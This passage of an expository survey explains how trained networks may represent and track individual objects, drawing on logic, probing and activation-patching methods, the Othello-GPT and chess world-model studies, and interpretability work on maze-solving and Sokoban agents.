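# How learned agents represent and keep track of individual objects

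## What it means for a network to represent an individual object

A neural network is a program that gets its abilities from training on examples rather than from rules somebody wrote. Networks play board games, steer robots, predict the next frames of a video and answer questions about stories. All of these tasks involve particular objects, such as a box, a pawn or a woman in a story. Researchers have looked inside trained networks for states that stand for such objects, and have studied what happens to a state when its object moves, disappears or turns out to be a different object. An *internal referent* is an internal state that stands for one particular object and that the network uses when it deals with that object. The definition requires use because a network can contain information that it doesn't use.

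For example, two identical-looking red balls lie on a table, one on the left and one on the right. Someone lifts each in turn and feels that the left ball, which has a lead core, is heavier than the right ball, which is hollow. The left ball then rolls behind an upright screen, while the right ball stays where it is.

A network that receives this scene, as video or as a written description, might encode the *kind* of thing involved (there are red balls), *locations* (a red ball is on the right and another is behind the screen), or *individuals* (this ball, which used to be on the left, is now behind the screen). These codes usually lead to the same output, so they are easy to confuse. The last two differ in how many arrangements they distinguish. Each ball can be on the left, on the right or behind the screen, so a code that tracks which ball is which distinguishes 3 × 3 = 9 arrangements.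 A code that only counts the red balls at each place distinguishes 6. If two balls in different places swap, only the code for individuals changes.

The lead core makes the difference matter for prediction. When a red ball rolls out from behind the screen, the six-way code is enough to predict its colour but not its weight. A note of the form "heavy thing behind the screen" describes a place and would also give the right answer, but it would have to follow the ball out from behind the screen and through every later move. Storing information that follows an object in this way is already most of what it means to keep track of an individual. Scenes in which nothing moves are therefore weak evidence for or against a network's ability to represent individual objects.

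### The picture from logic

Logic has a very clean account of what it is for facts to concern individuals. Veltman (2009), in *Basic Logic 5*, defines a model for a first-order language (the standard logical language, with names, predicates, "all" and "some") as a pair ⟨D, I⟩. D, the domain, is a non-empty set of objects. I, the interpretation, assigns a member of D to each constant, which is to say each name, and a set of objects or of ordered pairs of objects to each predicate. With the left ball behind the screen, the scene comes out like this:

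- D = {d₁, d₂, d₃}, the two balls and the screen
- I(a) = d₁, I(b) = d₂, I(s) = d₃
- I(Ball) = I(Red) = {d₁, d₂}
- I(Heavy) = {d₁}
- I(Behind) = {⟨d₁, d₃⟩}
- identity: {⟨d₁, d₁⟩, ⟨d₂, d₂⟩, ⟨d₃, d₃⟩}

These lines determine whether each sentence in the little language is true. Behind(a, s) is true because ⟨d₁, d₃⟩ is in the set for Behind. Heavy(b) is false. However alike the balls look, a = b is false because the two names refer to different members of D. Rose-Hulman's lecture slides *First Order Structures* also write identity as a set of pairs, with each object paired with itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* classes "=" as a logical symbol with a fixed meaning, so whoever builds the model can choose which balls are heavy but not which pairs count as identical.

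To handle movement, the model must also make truth relative to a time. The encyclopedia's example is a sentence about a man who kills all the pigeons in his loft today. It covers the pigeons there today, but not the ones that replace them tomorrow. On the table, Behind is empty at time 1 and contains ⟨d₁, d₃⟩ at time 2, while D and the names stay the same. Suppose a ball rolls out at time 3 and somebody names it c. If I(c) = d₁, then a = c is true, and Heavy(c) follows from Heavy(a).

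The logician stipulates that c is a, and the logical model doesn't specify how anyone would find this out. A network gets pixels or words without any stipulations, so there is little reason to expect it to contain ⟨D, I⟩. The logical model is useful because it defines the right answers, so we can see where a network's answers differ from them.

Two ideas from outside formal logic are closer to a network's situation, since they concern information that builds up gradually. One is the *discourse referent*, from linguistics. Karttunen (1968), in *What Do Referential Indices Refer To?*, used the term for an item that a later pronoun or description can refer back to, whether or not a lasting object in the world corresponds to it. In *Discourse Referents* (1969), Karttunen imagines a device that keeps track of the individuals in a conversation. The device needs an entry for the car after "I have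 a car", so that a later "it" has something to refer to, but not after "I don't have a car". Later theories in this family add a procedure for extending the representation with each new sentence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discourse Representation Theory*.

Philosophers and psychologists use the term *mental file* for a representation that refers to one object and collects information received from it. On the view described in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Mental Files*, a review of François Recanati's book, a thinker can freely combine pieces of information only if they are in the same file. Philosophers disagree about what ties a file to its object. Vision seems to have a simple version, the object file. Murez and Recanati's *Mental Files in Psychology, Philosophy, and Linguistics* describes what people see when one thing goes behind an obstacle and another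 comes out. They cannot help seeing a single object that lasted throughout, even if a yellow ball went in and a red cup came out, and even if they know that these are different objects. So human vision, too, departs from the logical model in places, by continuing to see one individual where there are two.

### Five questions

The same five questions apply to any system that might contain internal referents. For the two balls, passing and failing would look like this:

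| Question | Pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Separation.** Does the network keep two similar objects separate? | The states for a and b differ although the balls look the same, and a change to one leaves the other alone. | One "red ball" state serves for both. When a moves, the network's prediction has b moving as well. |
| **Binding.** Does it attach properties to the right object? | "Heavy" goes with the ball behind the screen, "hollow" with the ball in view. | Both properties are present but crossed over: the answer for the visible ball is "heavy". |
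| **Persistence.** Does the state last while the object is out of view or unmentioned? | After a long delay the network still places a behind the screen and still has its weight. | The state fades. The ball that rolls out gets a fresh state with no weight attached. |
| **Revision.** Does the state change correctly on news? | A hand reaches behind the screen and takes a away. The network stops predicting a ball there, and nothing about b changes. | The network goes on predicting that a will roll out, or it drops b as well. |
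| **Merger.** Do two states come together when they prove to concern one object? | A second camera shows a scratched red ball, c. Once it is clear that c is a, the network's answers have one ball, heavy and scratched. | The network counts three balls, or gives "scratched" for c and "unknown" for a. |

A network that does well on one of these may not do well on the next. It could bind every property correctly while both balls are in view, then lose all the bindings when the screen hides them. Persistence and revision can even conflict, because a state that lasts through a long period without evidence may also remain after evidence that its object has gone.

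In *Mental Files and Identity*, Recanati distinguishes *linking* two files, so that information can flow between them, from *merging* them into one, and holds that a judgment of identity ordinarily only links them. A network could do either, so it hasn't necessarily failed if it still has two states after the news about c. It succeeds if it can now use both the scratch and the weight in the same answer.

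### What there is to look at

*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) uses a credit-scoring network as its running example. Each unit, or neuron, takes in a list of numbers, applies a mathematical function and passes on the result. The neurons are arranged in layers, and every connection between layers has a weight that sets how much it contributes. Training changes the weights in small steps, in whatever direction lowers the error. The network has 10 layers of 128 neurons, with about 150,000 connections. A rejected applicant points at a neuron in the middle, where the number 13,483 has appeared, and asks what that number means about her. The bank first replies that it doesn't mean anything by itself.

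Numbers like 13,483 are *activations*, which change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed after training. Nearly all the research on internal referents is an attempt to improve on the bank's reply.

Most language models, and many recent agents, are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words, pieces of words, patches of an image) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, at each token position. This vector is the *residual stream*, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Information passes between positions by *attention*. The network computes a query vector at one position and key vectors at the positions available to it, compares the query with each key, and copies information in proportion to the match. Take the text "The left ball is heavy. The left ball rolls behind the screen. The ball behind the screen is". For the network to continue with "heavy",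 attention has to bring the weight to the last position from the first sentence, which doesn't mention the screen. Some chain of matches must connect the two, and its links could be a word, a place in the order of mention, or something more like a file on the ball.

### Probes, and what they can't show

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a particular fact from a network's activations. They run many clips of the balls through the network, save the activations x at one layer, and label each clip with the fact, such as whether the ball behind the screen is the heavy one. They fit the probe on some clips and test it on others. A *linear* probe computes a weighted sum, w·x + b, and answers yes when the sum is above zero, so it can succeed only if the fact lies along some direction in activation space. A *nonlinear* probe has at least one hidden layer and can also read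 facts that don't lie along a single direction. But a strong enough probe can work out the fact from other information in the activations, so its success doesn't show that the network had worked out the fact itself.

Researchers use two standard checks on whether a probe's accuracy reflects what the network represents. In a *control task*, they assign each type of starting arrangement a label by coin toss, keep those labels fixed, and train the same kind of probe to predict them. Because the labels are arbitrary, a probe that predicts them well has memorised them. A score of 92% on the real labels is therefore weak evidence if the probe scores 88% on the random ones, but much stronger evidence if it scores 52%. In an *untrained-network baseline*, they probe a network with the same architecture but random weights. Random layers still pass on much of their input in scrambled form, so a probe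 can often recover something like a ball's position. Only the margin above this baseline might reflect something the network learned.

Neither check establishes whether a probe is detecting an individual object or only a property that always accompanies it. If the heavy ball starts on the left in every clip, a probe for "the heavy ball" may be detecting only its starting position. The test clips therefore have to vary where the heavy ball starts.

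And a perfect probe score would still leave open whether the network does anything with the information. Later layers may simply never read it.

### Activation patching, by hand

*Activation patching* tests whether a network uses the information in particular activations. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies those activations from one run into the other, runs the remaining layers, and checks whether the output changes as predicted.

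A made-up network shows the arithmetic. Its middle layer has three activations, and its score for the answer "heavy" is

score = 4x₁ + 0x₂ + x₃ − 3,

which the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns into a probability. In clip H the heavy ball rolls behind the screen; in clip L the hollow ball does. Both x₁ and x₂ are 1 in clip H and 0 in clip L. The remaining activation, x₃, only marks that something is behind the screen, so it is 1 in both.

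| Run | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Score | Probability of "heavy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip H | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Clip L | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Clip L, with x₂ from clip H | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Clip L, with x₁ from clip H | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |

A probe on x₂ alone would get every clip right, even though x₂ has no effect on the answer. Patching x₁ produces the full change in the output.

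However, the patch has found only a state for a property in x₁, and an internal referent requires more than that. If a patch transfers *which ball* is behind the screen, everything in the output about the hidden ball should switch together, including its weight, the side of the table it started from, and any scratch on it. If the weight switches but the starting side doesn't, the patch has transferred a property without changing which ball is represented.

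Real networks rarely store a fact in a single neuron. A fact may instead occupy a *subspace*, a small set of directions in activation space, each of which can mix many neurons. Suppose two activations encode the hidden ball's weight w (1 for heavy, 0 for hollow) along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and its position p behind the screen along (−0.8, 0.6). A clip with w = 1 and p = 0 gives the activations (0.6, 0.8), and a clip with w = 0 and p = 1 gives (−0.8, 0.6). Copying just the first number from the heavy clip into the hollow one produces (0.6, 0.6), which raises w to 0.84 but also changes p from 1 to −0.12. Copying only the component along (0.6, 0.8) produces (−0.2, 1.4), which changes w to 1 and leaves p at 1.

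In the toy example, the directions can be read off directly. When they can't be, *distributed alignment search* can learn them. The researcher writes down a small causal model of the task, such as "the answer is the weight of whichever ball is behind the screen", and uses it to compute what the output should be after a swap. Gradient descent then adjusts the candidate directions until swaps along them give those outputs, while the network's own weights stay frozen. The researcher can test whether the directions still give the predicted outputs on new pairs of clips, although a flexible enough search can find alignments that mean little.

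### Why expect a world model at all

"World model" is a loose term that covers predictive dynamics models, video generators and learned simulators, among other things (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026). For internal referents, the relevant world model is the part of a trained network's internal state and computation that carries information about its surroundings and how they change. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) gives a similar definition, which starts from a belief about hidden states and a mechanism for updating it as observations arrive.

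*General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) argues mathematically that capable agents must have a model of their environment. It considers an agent that chooses actions based on a goal and the history so far, and assumes that for every goal of up to n sequential steps, the agent's success rate is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. It proves that the agent's choices alone are enough to reconstruct the environment's transition probabilities (the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action).

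The proof rests on goals with two incompatible branches. Let the agent push a ball towards the screen a hundred times, and let its opening move commit it either to "the ball comes out at the far side at most k times" or to "more than k times". A competent agent takes the likelier branch. As k rises from zero, its choice flips at some point, and if the flip comes near k = 70, the chance that a single push sends the ball through is about 0.7. For a true probability P, the error of the estimate is at most

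√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

in the form that Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, a retitled version of the paper, give it. With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, goals of 51 steps pin the probability down to within about 0.10, and goals of 201 steps to within about 0.05. An agent that only pursues immediate outcomes escapes the result entirely: it can be optimal while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the transitions with low average error even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

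This strongly supports looking inside agents, but it does not fully cover the case of the two balls. The theorem applies to environments that the agent observes in full, and it shows that a model can be recovered from the agent's choices, not that the agent plans with it. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and act partly at random. This extension is of limited help with hidden balls. Its goals concern the true states rather than what the agent observes, and the best policy for them moves mostly at random after the opening choice, so an agent can reach a goal without any sign that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals concerned observations instead, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying environment.

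The memory result in *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) is more useful for the screen example. It applies to pairs of histories that end in the same observation, which here is a red ball on the right and a screen. The heavy ball went behind the screen in one history, and the hollow ball did in the other. The agent bets on whether the hidden ball, once it rolls out, will stop short after a push. The chance of this is 0.9 in one history and 0.1 in the other. If the agent's memory is the same in both histories, it bets the same way in both, and its average success rate is 0.5 when 0.9 was possible. This 44% shortfall matches the general bound. If only one bet in ten depends on which ball is hidden, the guaranteed shortfall drops to 4.4%, and if none does, it is zero. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must distinguish between states when its goals never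 depend on the difference, so a network that never had to tell the two balls apart in training may well not do so.

Even where the pressure exists, these proofs are not about objects. The environment in Richens and colleagues is a plain set of states. If the nine arrangements of the balls are numbered 1 to 9, a table of the chance of passing from each number to each other under every action is a complete world model of where the balls go, but it has no separate entry for either ball. Another agent might have one part of its code for ball a and another for ball b, and make all the same choices as an agent that uses the table. Finding out which kind an agent is therefore requires examining its internals.

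## Pieces on a board: Othello and chess models

Board games are convenient for studying what a network represents, because a short program can work out the true position after every move, which can then be compared with what is decoded from the network. Most of the work in this area builds on one experiment with Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap a line of opposing discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A move at one edge can therefore change the colour of discs on the far side, and a list of moves shows which squares have discs but not what colour the discs are now.

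### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on such lists alone. Each game was a string of up to 60 tokens, one for each square that a player can fill, and the network learned to predict the next token. The training data did not include a board, the two colours or the rule about trapping. Othello-GPT has eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers. The researchers trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games.

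On new games, the top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time for the random-game version, 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation as the explanation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations at one layer. Linear probes did badly, with error rates of at least 20% on the trained network, compared with about 27% on an untrained one. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer reached error rates as low as 1.7% on the network trained on random games and 9.4% on the one trained on championship games, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

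The untrained network's baseline error of 26% is about what a probe would get by identifying every empty square and guessing the colour of every disc at random. Averaged over a game, about 53% of the squares hold a disc, and such a probe would get half of those wrong, or about 27% of all squares. The trained network's advantage is in the colours, which depend on all the flips so far.

Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses this information by editing its activations. To change a white disc on E6 to black, for example, they ran the network on the game, adjusted the activations at the last token by gradient descent until the probe classified E6 as black, and let the remaining layers finish the computation. They had to repeat the adjustment at each later layer because the network partly restored the original colour. If N moves are legal on the edited board, the network's top N predictions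 should be those moves. By this measure, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, counting both wrong and missing moves, compared with 2.68 without the edit.

That result was for boards that can occur in a real game. Li and colleagues also edited the activations to describe boards that no legal sequence of moves can reach, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This result is more impressive because the network can't have learned from examples which moves are legal on a board that never occurs.

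### Black and white, mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that linear probes can read the board from Li and colleagues' network if each disc is labelled by whether it belongs to the current player ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels the probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for black and white. Li and colleagues had concluded that the network's code for the board was nonlinear because they labelled the discs black and white.

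A little algebra shows why such a small change matters. Let m be +1 for a disc of mine and −1 for one of yours, and let p be +1 when the current player is black and −1 when it is white. A disc is black exactly when m and p have the same sign. A linear probe that tries to detect black discs from these two numbers needs w₁m + w₂p + b to be

- positive for m = p = 1 and for m = p = −1, which add up to 2b > 0
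- negative for m = 1, p = −1 and for m = −1, p = 1, which add up to 2b < 0.

No choice of weights can satisfy both lines. A hidden layer can compare the two signs, and Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, guesses that the original nonlinear probe had learned to do this. The clue was a neuron in layer 5 that was active on odd moves when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even moves when the colours were reversed. A linear probe for black and white works nearly perfectly if it handles only odd moves or only even ones.

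The new labels also made the edits much simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's colour by adding a multiple of one direction to the residual stream, without gradient descent. This gave 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Erasing a disc gave 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73.

Their untrained baseline is less convincing. A probe on a network with random weights scored about 35%, which is worse than always answering "empty" (about 47%). A fairer baseline is 61.8%, the score for giving each square its most common state at that point in the game. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses a stricter baseline for the same network. It measures how well each square can be predicted from who played there and how long ago, without computing any flips, and counts only what the probe adds to that prediction. The claim that the network tracks the board holds up in this test, most strongly with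 the labels "mine" and "yours".

When a probe fails, the network may still represent the information in terms that nobody has tried. Because the rules of Othello are the same for both players, "mine" and "yours" are more useful for predicting both players' moves than "black" and "white", which seem natural to a person watching the game. Nanda and colleagues call the danger of assuming such human terms "projecting our preconceptions". A sparse autoencoder can reduce this danger by re-expressing activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary, which it learns without labels. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) uses both sparse autoencoders and linear probes to look for signs of rule violations inside Othello-GPT. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) instead applies new probing methods to several language models.

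The labels also limit what a successful probe can show. Every label in these experiments describes the state of a particular square, such as E6. This makes no difference in Othello, because a disc stays on the square where it was placed until the game ends, and only its colour can change. A representation of the squares is therefore also a representation of the discs.

### Chess, where the pieces move

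Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained 8-layer and 16-layer transformers on 16 million human chess games. The networks received each game in standard notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", one character at a time. More than 99% of the networks' moves were legal. A linear probe assigned each square one of 13 labels, either empty or one of six piece types belonging to either player. The best probe was right on 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for a probe on an untrained network.

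The same techniques had given poor results on the championship version of Othello-GPT, which was trained on human games. Karvonen suspected that this model had too little training data. The techniques worked on the chess model, whose dataset was 120 times the size of the larger of the two championship collections.

Karvonen edited the network's activations to delete a piece. If the network was about to move the pawn on c2, for example, he subtracted the direction for "my pawn on c2" from the residual stream and left the written record of the game unchanged. He then sampled five new moves and checked whether they were legal on a board without that pawn. Before the edit, 40.5% of moves were legal, and the illegal ones typically moved the missing piece. After the edit, 92% were legal.

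The edit also made the positions of the other pawns less distinct. This is a partial failure of separation, since a change to one pawn should leave the others alone. But the edit itself may be at fault, because the directions for pawns on different squares could overlap, so that subtracting one removes part of the others. Karvonen also found that adjusting the strength of the edit to each position raised the success rate to about 98%, which suggests that part of the problem was using the same strength for every position.

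Newer work has tested language models not trained specifically on chess. *A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling* (2026) fitted 737 linear probes to Qwen and Mistral models as they read chess games. The probes did better than chance on both, but clearly worse on Mistral. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) makes the exact board position the target, and its benchmark of 10 million games compares how well different architectures track that position from the moves.

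### Many local rules

Nanda and colleagues traced part of how Othello-GPT works out the discs' colours from a list of moves. The model has only eight layers, so it can't replay a game by making sixty board updates in a row, one per layer. In the first layer, attention gives later positions in the list information about which squares have been played. A probe for empty squares is 76.8% accurate just before this step and 98.9% just after it. Nanda and colleagues also found a direction for each square that marks whether the latest move flipped its disc, and subtracting it changed the predicted moves roughly as expected.

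Researchers who reverse-engineered in more detail how the network tracks the colours came to think that it relies on many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. For example, one rule might change the colour of B4 if the latest move was at A4, B4 is yours and C4 is mine. The researchers could not rule out that a single compact algorithm runs alongside the rules.

The model also seems to use local rules to choose moves. Nanda describes a neuron that appears to detect when C0 is empty, D1 holds an opponent's piece and E2 holds one of the current player's (he numbers rows from zero). These squares lie on a diagonal, so this arrangement makes C0 a legal move. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses decision trees to search for neurons that follow rules.

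A network that uses a bag of rules can still have a world model in the sense used so far. The rules explain how the network computes the colours, and the edits show that later layers use the colours however they were computed. But a collection of local rules can be less reliable than a replay of the game, which is right for every position, because the rules can have gaps.

The network also has shortcuts for finding legal moves without the complete board. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game, most squares are full and an empty one is more likely to be playable, so a cruder method may be good enough. The board probes also become less accurate at this stage. Yet editing the network's representation of the board still cut the errors from 1.99 to 0.11 late in the game, so the network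 seems to use the board and the shortcuts together.

Li and colleagues report something similar for persistence. Moderately sized nonlinear probes were most accurate on squares that had been in their current state for a while, and less accurate on squares that had just changed or had stayed the same for many moves. Li and colleagues interpret the decline for long-unchanged squares as forgetting. Discs in Othello are never hidden, but the square doesn't appear in the input again, so the information has to last without being repeated.

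### Good predictions without a coherent board

A network can be nearly perfect at predicting legal moves and still represent very little about the board. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 that has 7 columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

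Their tests therefore look at longer continuations. For *compression*, they take two openings that lead to the same board and sample 30 continuations from the network after one of them. The pair passes only if the network also gives every move in those continuations a probability above 1% after the other opening. For *distinction*, they take two different boards. Some continuations are legal on only one of the boards, and they compare these with the continuations that the network accepts for only one board. Recall is the share of the true differences that the network reproduces, and precision is the share of the network's differences that are true.

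| Network | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Othello-GPT, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello-GPT, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The version trained on random games scores very well. This is informative because a model can have high probe accuracy and still score badly. In the same work, a transformer trained on shortest routes for New York taxi trips scored only 0.10 on compression, even though a linear probe could read the taxi's current intersection from it 91% of the time.

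The zero for the championship version needs more careful interpretation, because in games between people, the moves so far are evidence about the players as well as the board. Karvonen found that his larger chess network represents player skill. A probe could tell weak players from strong ones 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network. An ideal predictor of human moves could therefore make different predictions after two openings that lead to the same board, without being wrong about the board.

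But Vafa and colleagues also tested *detours*, and those results are harder to dismiss. They let the network play out games and occasionally replaced its move with a random legal one. When each move had a 1% chance of being replaced, the share of games that the championship version completed legally fell from 100% to 66%. Only about 45% of 60-move games would contain any replacement at that rate, so a single unexpected move was usually enough to cause an illegal one later. At a 10% chance, it completed only 5% of games legally. The random-game version stayed at 97% or above even when half of the moves were replaced. Its training games contained every sort of odd move, but there were also far more of them, so it isn't clear whether variety or quantity made the difference. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests chess models in a similar way, with adversarially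 chosen move sequences.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test whether training on moves prepares a network to learn other things about the board. They give every board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the network on a small sample of labelled games, and record its answers for other games, repeating this with many sets of labels. If the network generalises by board, two games that end in the same position should get the same answer as each other with every set of labels, and games that end in different positions should often get different answers. They score the network on each of these two measures, where 1 is perfect.

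A transformer trained on Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves gave the network no advantage on this test and made it more likely to treat different boards as the same.

The lumping was systematic. Different boards got more similar answers when they allowed the same next moves than when they allowed different ones. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong in ways that didn't change the set of legal moves. This is to be expected from Nayebi's result about memory, which gives no reason for an agent to distinguish two situations if nothing it does depends on the difference.

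The fine-tuning test doesn't prove that Othello-GPT has no board inside it. Vafa and colleagues trained new networks, and in one passage they report that about 90% of predictions were legal, compared with 99.99% for the original. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so the test measures what a network easily learns next, whereas the edits measure what the original network uses now. Both findings can be true if the network computes the board and uses it to choose moves but doesn't rely on it when learning something new.

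### Which knight?

Chess could test whether a network follows an individual piece. White starts with two identical knights, on b1 and g1. Suppose in one game the b1 knight goes to a3, back to b1 and then to c3, while the g1 knight goes to f3. In another game, the b1 knight goes through d2 to f3, and the g1 knight goes through e2 to c3. White makes four knight moves in each game. If all the other moves are the same, the final boards look identical, but each knight is on the square the other occupied in the first game.

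Karvonen's probes can't detect whether a model distinguishes between a player's two knights, because the label for f3 is "my knight" whichever one is there. The other chess studies discussed here don't test for this either, although such a test may exist elsewhere. An easy first step would be to train a probe to predict whether the knight on f3 came from b1 or g1. The data would have to balance the two routes to each square, or the probe could succeed by using the positions of the other pieces. Even then, success might only mean that the earlier moves can still be decoded from the activations.

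Showing that the network *uses* the knight's identity is harder, because the rules never depend on it. Both games allow the same moves from then on, so swapping the two knights inside the network shouldn't change which moves it treats as legal. The compression test would penalise a network that accepted different moves in the two games, so a network could score perfectly on it without distinguishing the two knights.

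Rooks come closer to requiring a network to track individual pieces, because a king can castle only with a rook that has never moved. If Black captures the rook on h1 and White's other rook later takes its place, White can't castle on that side, even if the pieces are on the right squares. But a network can handle this by storing a yes-or-no value for each side of the board and switching it to "no" when the original rook moves or is captured. That value is tied to a place, so the network doesn't have to follow the rook. It would need a record of the individual piece only in a game where pieces keep hidden properties as they move, such as a knight that isn't allowed to capture queens.

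## Goal objects in maze and block-pushing agents

The Othello and chess networks learned to continue game records. Reinforcement learning agents instead try out actions, and training strengthens the ones that lead to reward. If the reward depends on reaching or moving an object, information about that object is useful to the agent. Researchers can test whether an internal state represents the object by changing that state and watching where the agent goes.

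### Eleven channels for one piece of cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that another team had trained to find cheese in mazes. At every step the agent receives an image of the whole maze and either moves one square or stays put. Its network has 15 convolutional layers. Each layer slides the same small filters over every part of its input and outputs one grid, called a *channel*, for each filter, so the channels keep the layout of the image. About halfway through the network there are 128 channels of 16 × 16 numbers, or 32,768 activations.

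Mini and colleagues plotted the channels for the same maze with the cheese in different places and inspected the plots by eye. In 11 of the 128 channels, a patch of positive activation moved with the cheese. They didn't train a probe for this, since a probe could have computed the position itself. But a channel that appears to track the cheese might also carry other information, or have no effect on what the agent does.

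To test this, they replaced the eleven channels with values from a run on another maze. They checked whether this changed the agent's most probable action at the square where the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner separate. Across 200 mazes, the action changed 40% of the time if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and 11% of the time if it was in the same place. If the channels carried only the position of the cheese, the 11% figure should be close to zero.

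A further control gave weaker results. Across all the open squares of 30 mazes, the swap changed the action probabilities by an average of 1.26% when the other maze had its cheese in a random place, and by 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place. Swapping eleven other channels, picked at random, changed them by 0.54% and 0.60% respectively. The cheese channels therefore affect behaviour more than most, but much of their effect comes from something other than the cheese's location. Mini and colleagues point out that an average like this can hide a large change at a few important squares.

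### Redirecting the agent

In the simplest edit, Mini and colleagues changed a single activation. They picked a square in the maze and set the activation at the matching position in channel 55 (one of the eleven) to +5.5. The agent often walked to the chosen square and ignored the real cheese.

They measured success as the geometric mean of the step probabilities along the direct path to the target, which makes long and short paths comparable. In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, the average over all target squares was 0.647 for the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 for an edit to all eleven channels. If every step of a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the agent would walk the whole path without a detour only about 1.3% of the time, compared with about 2.6% at 0.695. It was hardest to redirect the agent to squares far from the route to the top-right corner. Putting real cheese on the target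 worked better than either edit, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

They could also make the agent less likely to go to the cheese. They ran the network on a maze with and without cheese, took the difference in activations, and subtracted it from the network's activations as the agent moved. In many mazes the agent then behaved as if the cheese were hidden. The same difference worked in a different maze, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Adding the difference instead did not make the agent more likely to go to the cheese.

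The cheese channels meet the use condition for an internal referent, at least in part, because changing them changes where the agent goes. It's less clear that they stand for a *particular* piece of cheese. When the researchers edited channel 55 in a maze with real cheese, they added a second mark and left the existing one in place. The channels can evidently hold two marks at once, and nothing in them indicates whether these represent two pieces of cheese or one piece in two possible places. Each training maze had only one piece, so the agent only needed to represent where the cheese was.

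### Where the cheese used to be

During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right of the maze. Mini and colleagues tested the agent on 5,239 mazes where the cheese was outside this block and the agent had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. In many of the others, it went towards the top right.

A statistical model given three distances predicted the agent's choice correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The agent was less likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was far from the top-right corner, when the path to it was long, and when the straight-line distance to it was large. The effect of straight-line distance is odd, because walls make that distance irrelevant to an agent that plans its route well. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing cheese nearby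 triggers the agent to pursue it.

The other team had trained a series of these networks, with the cheese in a top-right block that ranged from 1 × 1 to 15 × 15 squares. The networks trained with the two smallest blocks didn't pursue cheese outside the top-right region. With a 1 × 1 block, the cheese is always on the same square, so an agent can get every reward by going to that square, without representing the cheese. This fits Nayebi's result about memory.

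Mini and colleagues favour the view that the corner is a second goal, rather than a place where the agent still expects to find cheese. They derived another set of changes from a maze with a newly opened path to the extreme top right, and adding these made the agent more likely to head for the corner. When they added these changes and subtracted the ones for cheese at the same time, both had their usual effect. In most of their examples with cheese-channel values from a maze with cheese at the bottom right, the agent still went to the top right. The channels clearly marked the cheese, but the corner attracted the agent more strongly.

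### Sokoban: a plan written on the squares

Sokoban is harder because the agent has to move objects, not just reach one. It walks around a walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined an agent with a recurrent network, which carries its internal state from one step to the next. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before every move. Each layer stores 32 numbers for each square of the 8 × 8 board. The agent is "model-free", meaning that its designers didn't build in a component for predicting what an action will do, so any such prediction has to come from training.

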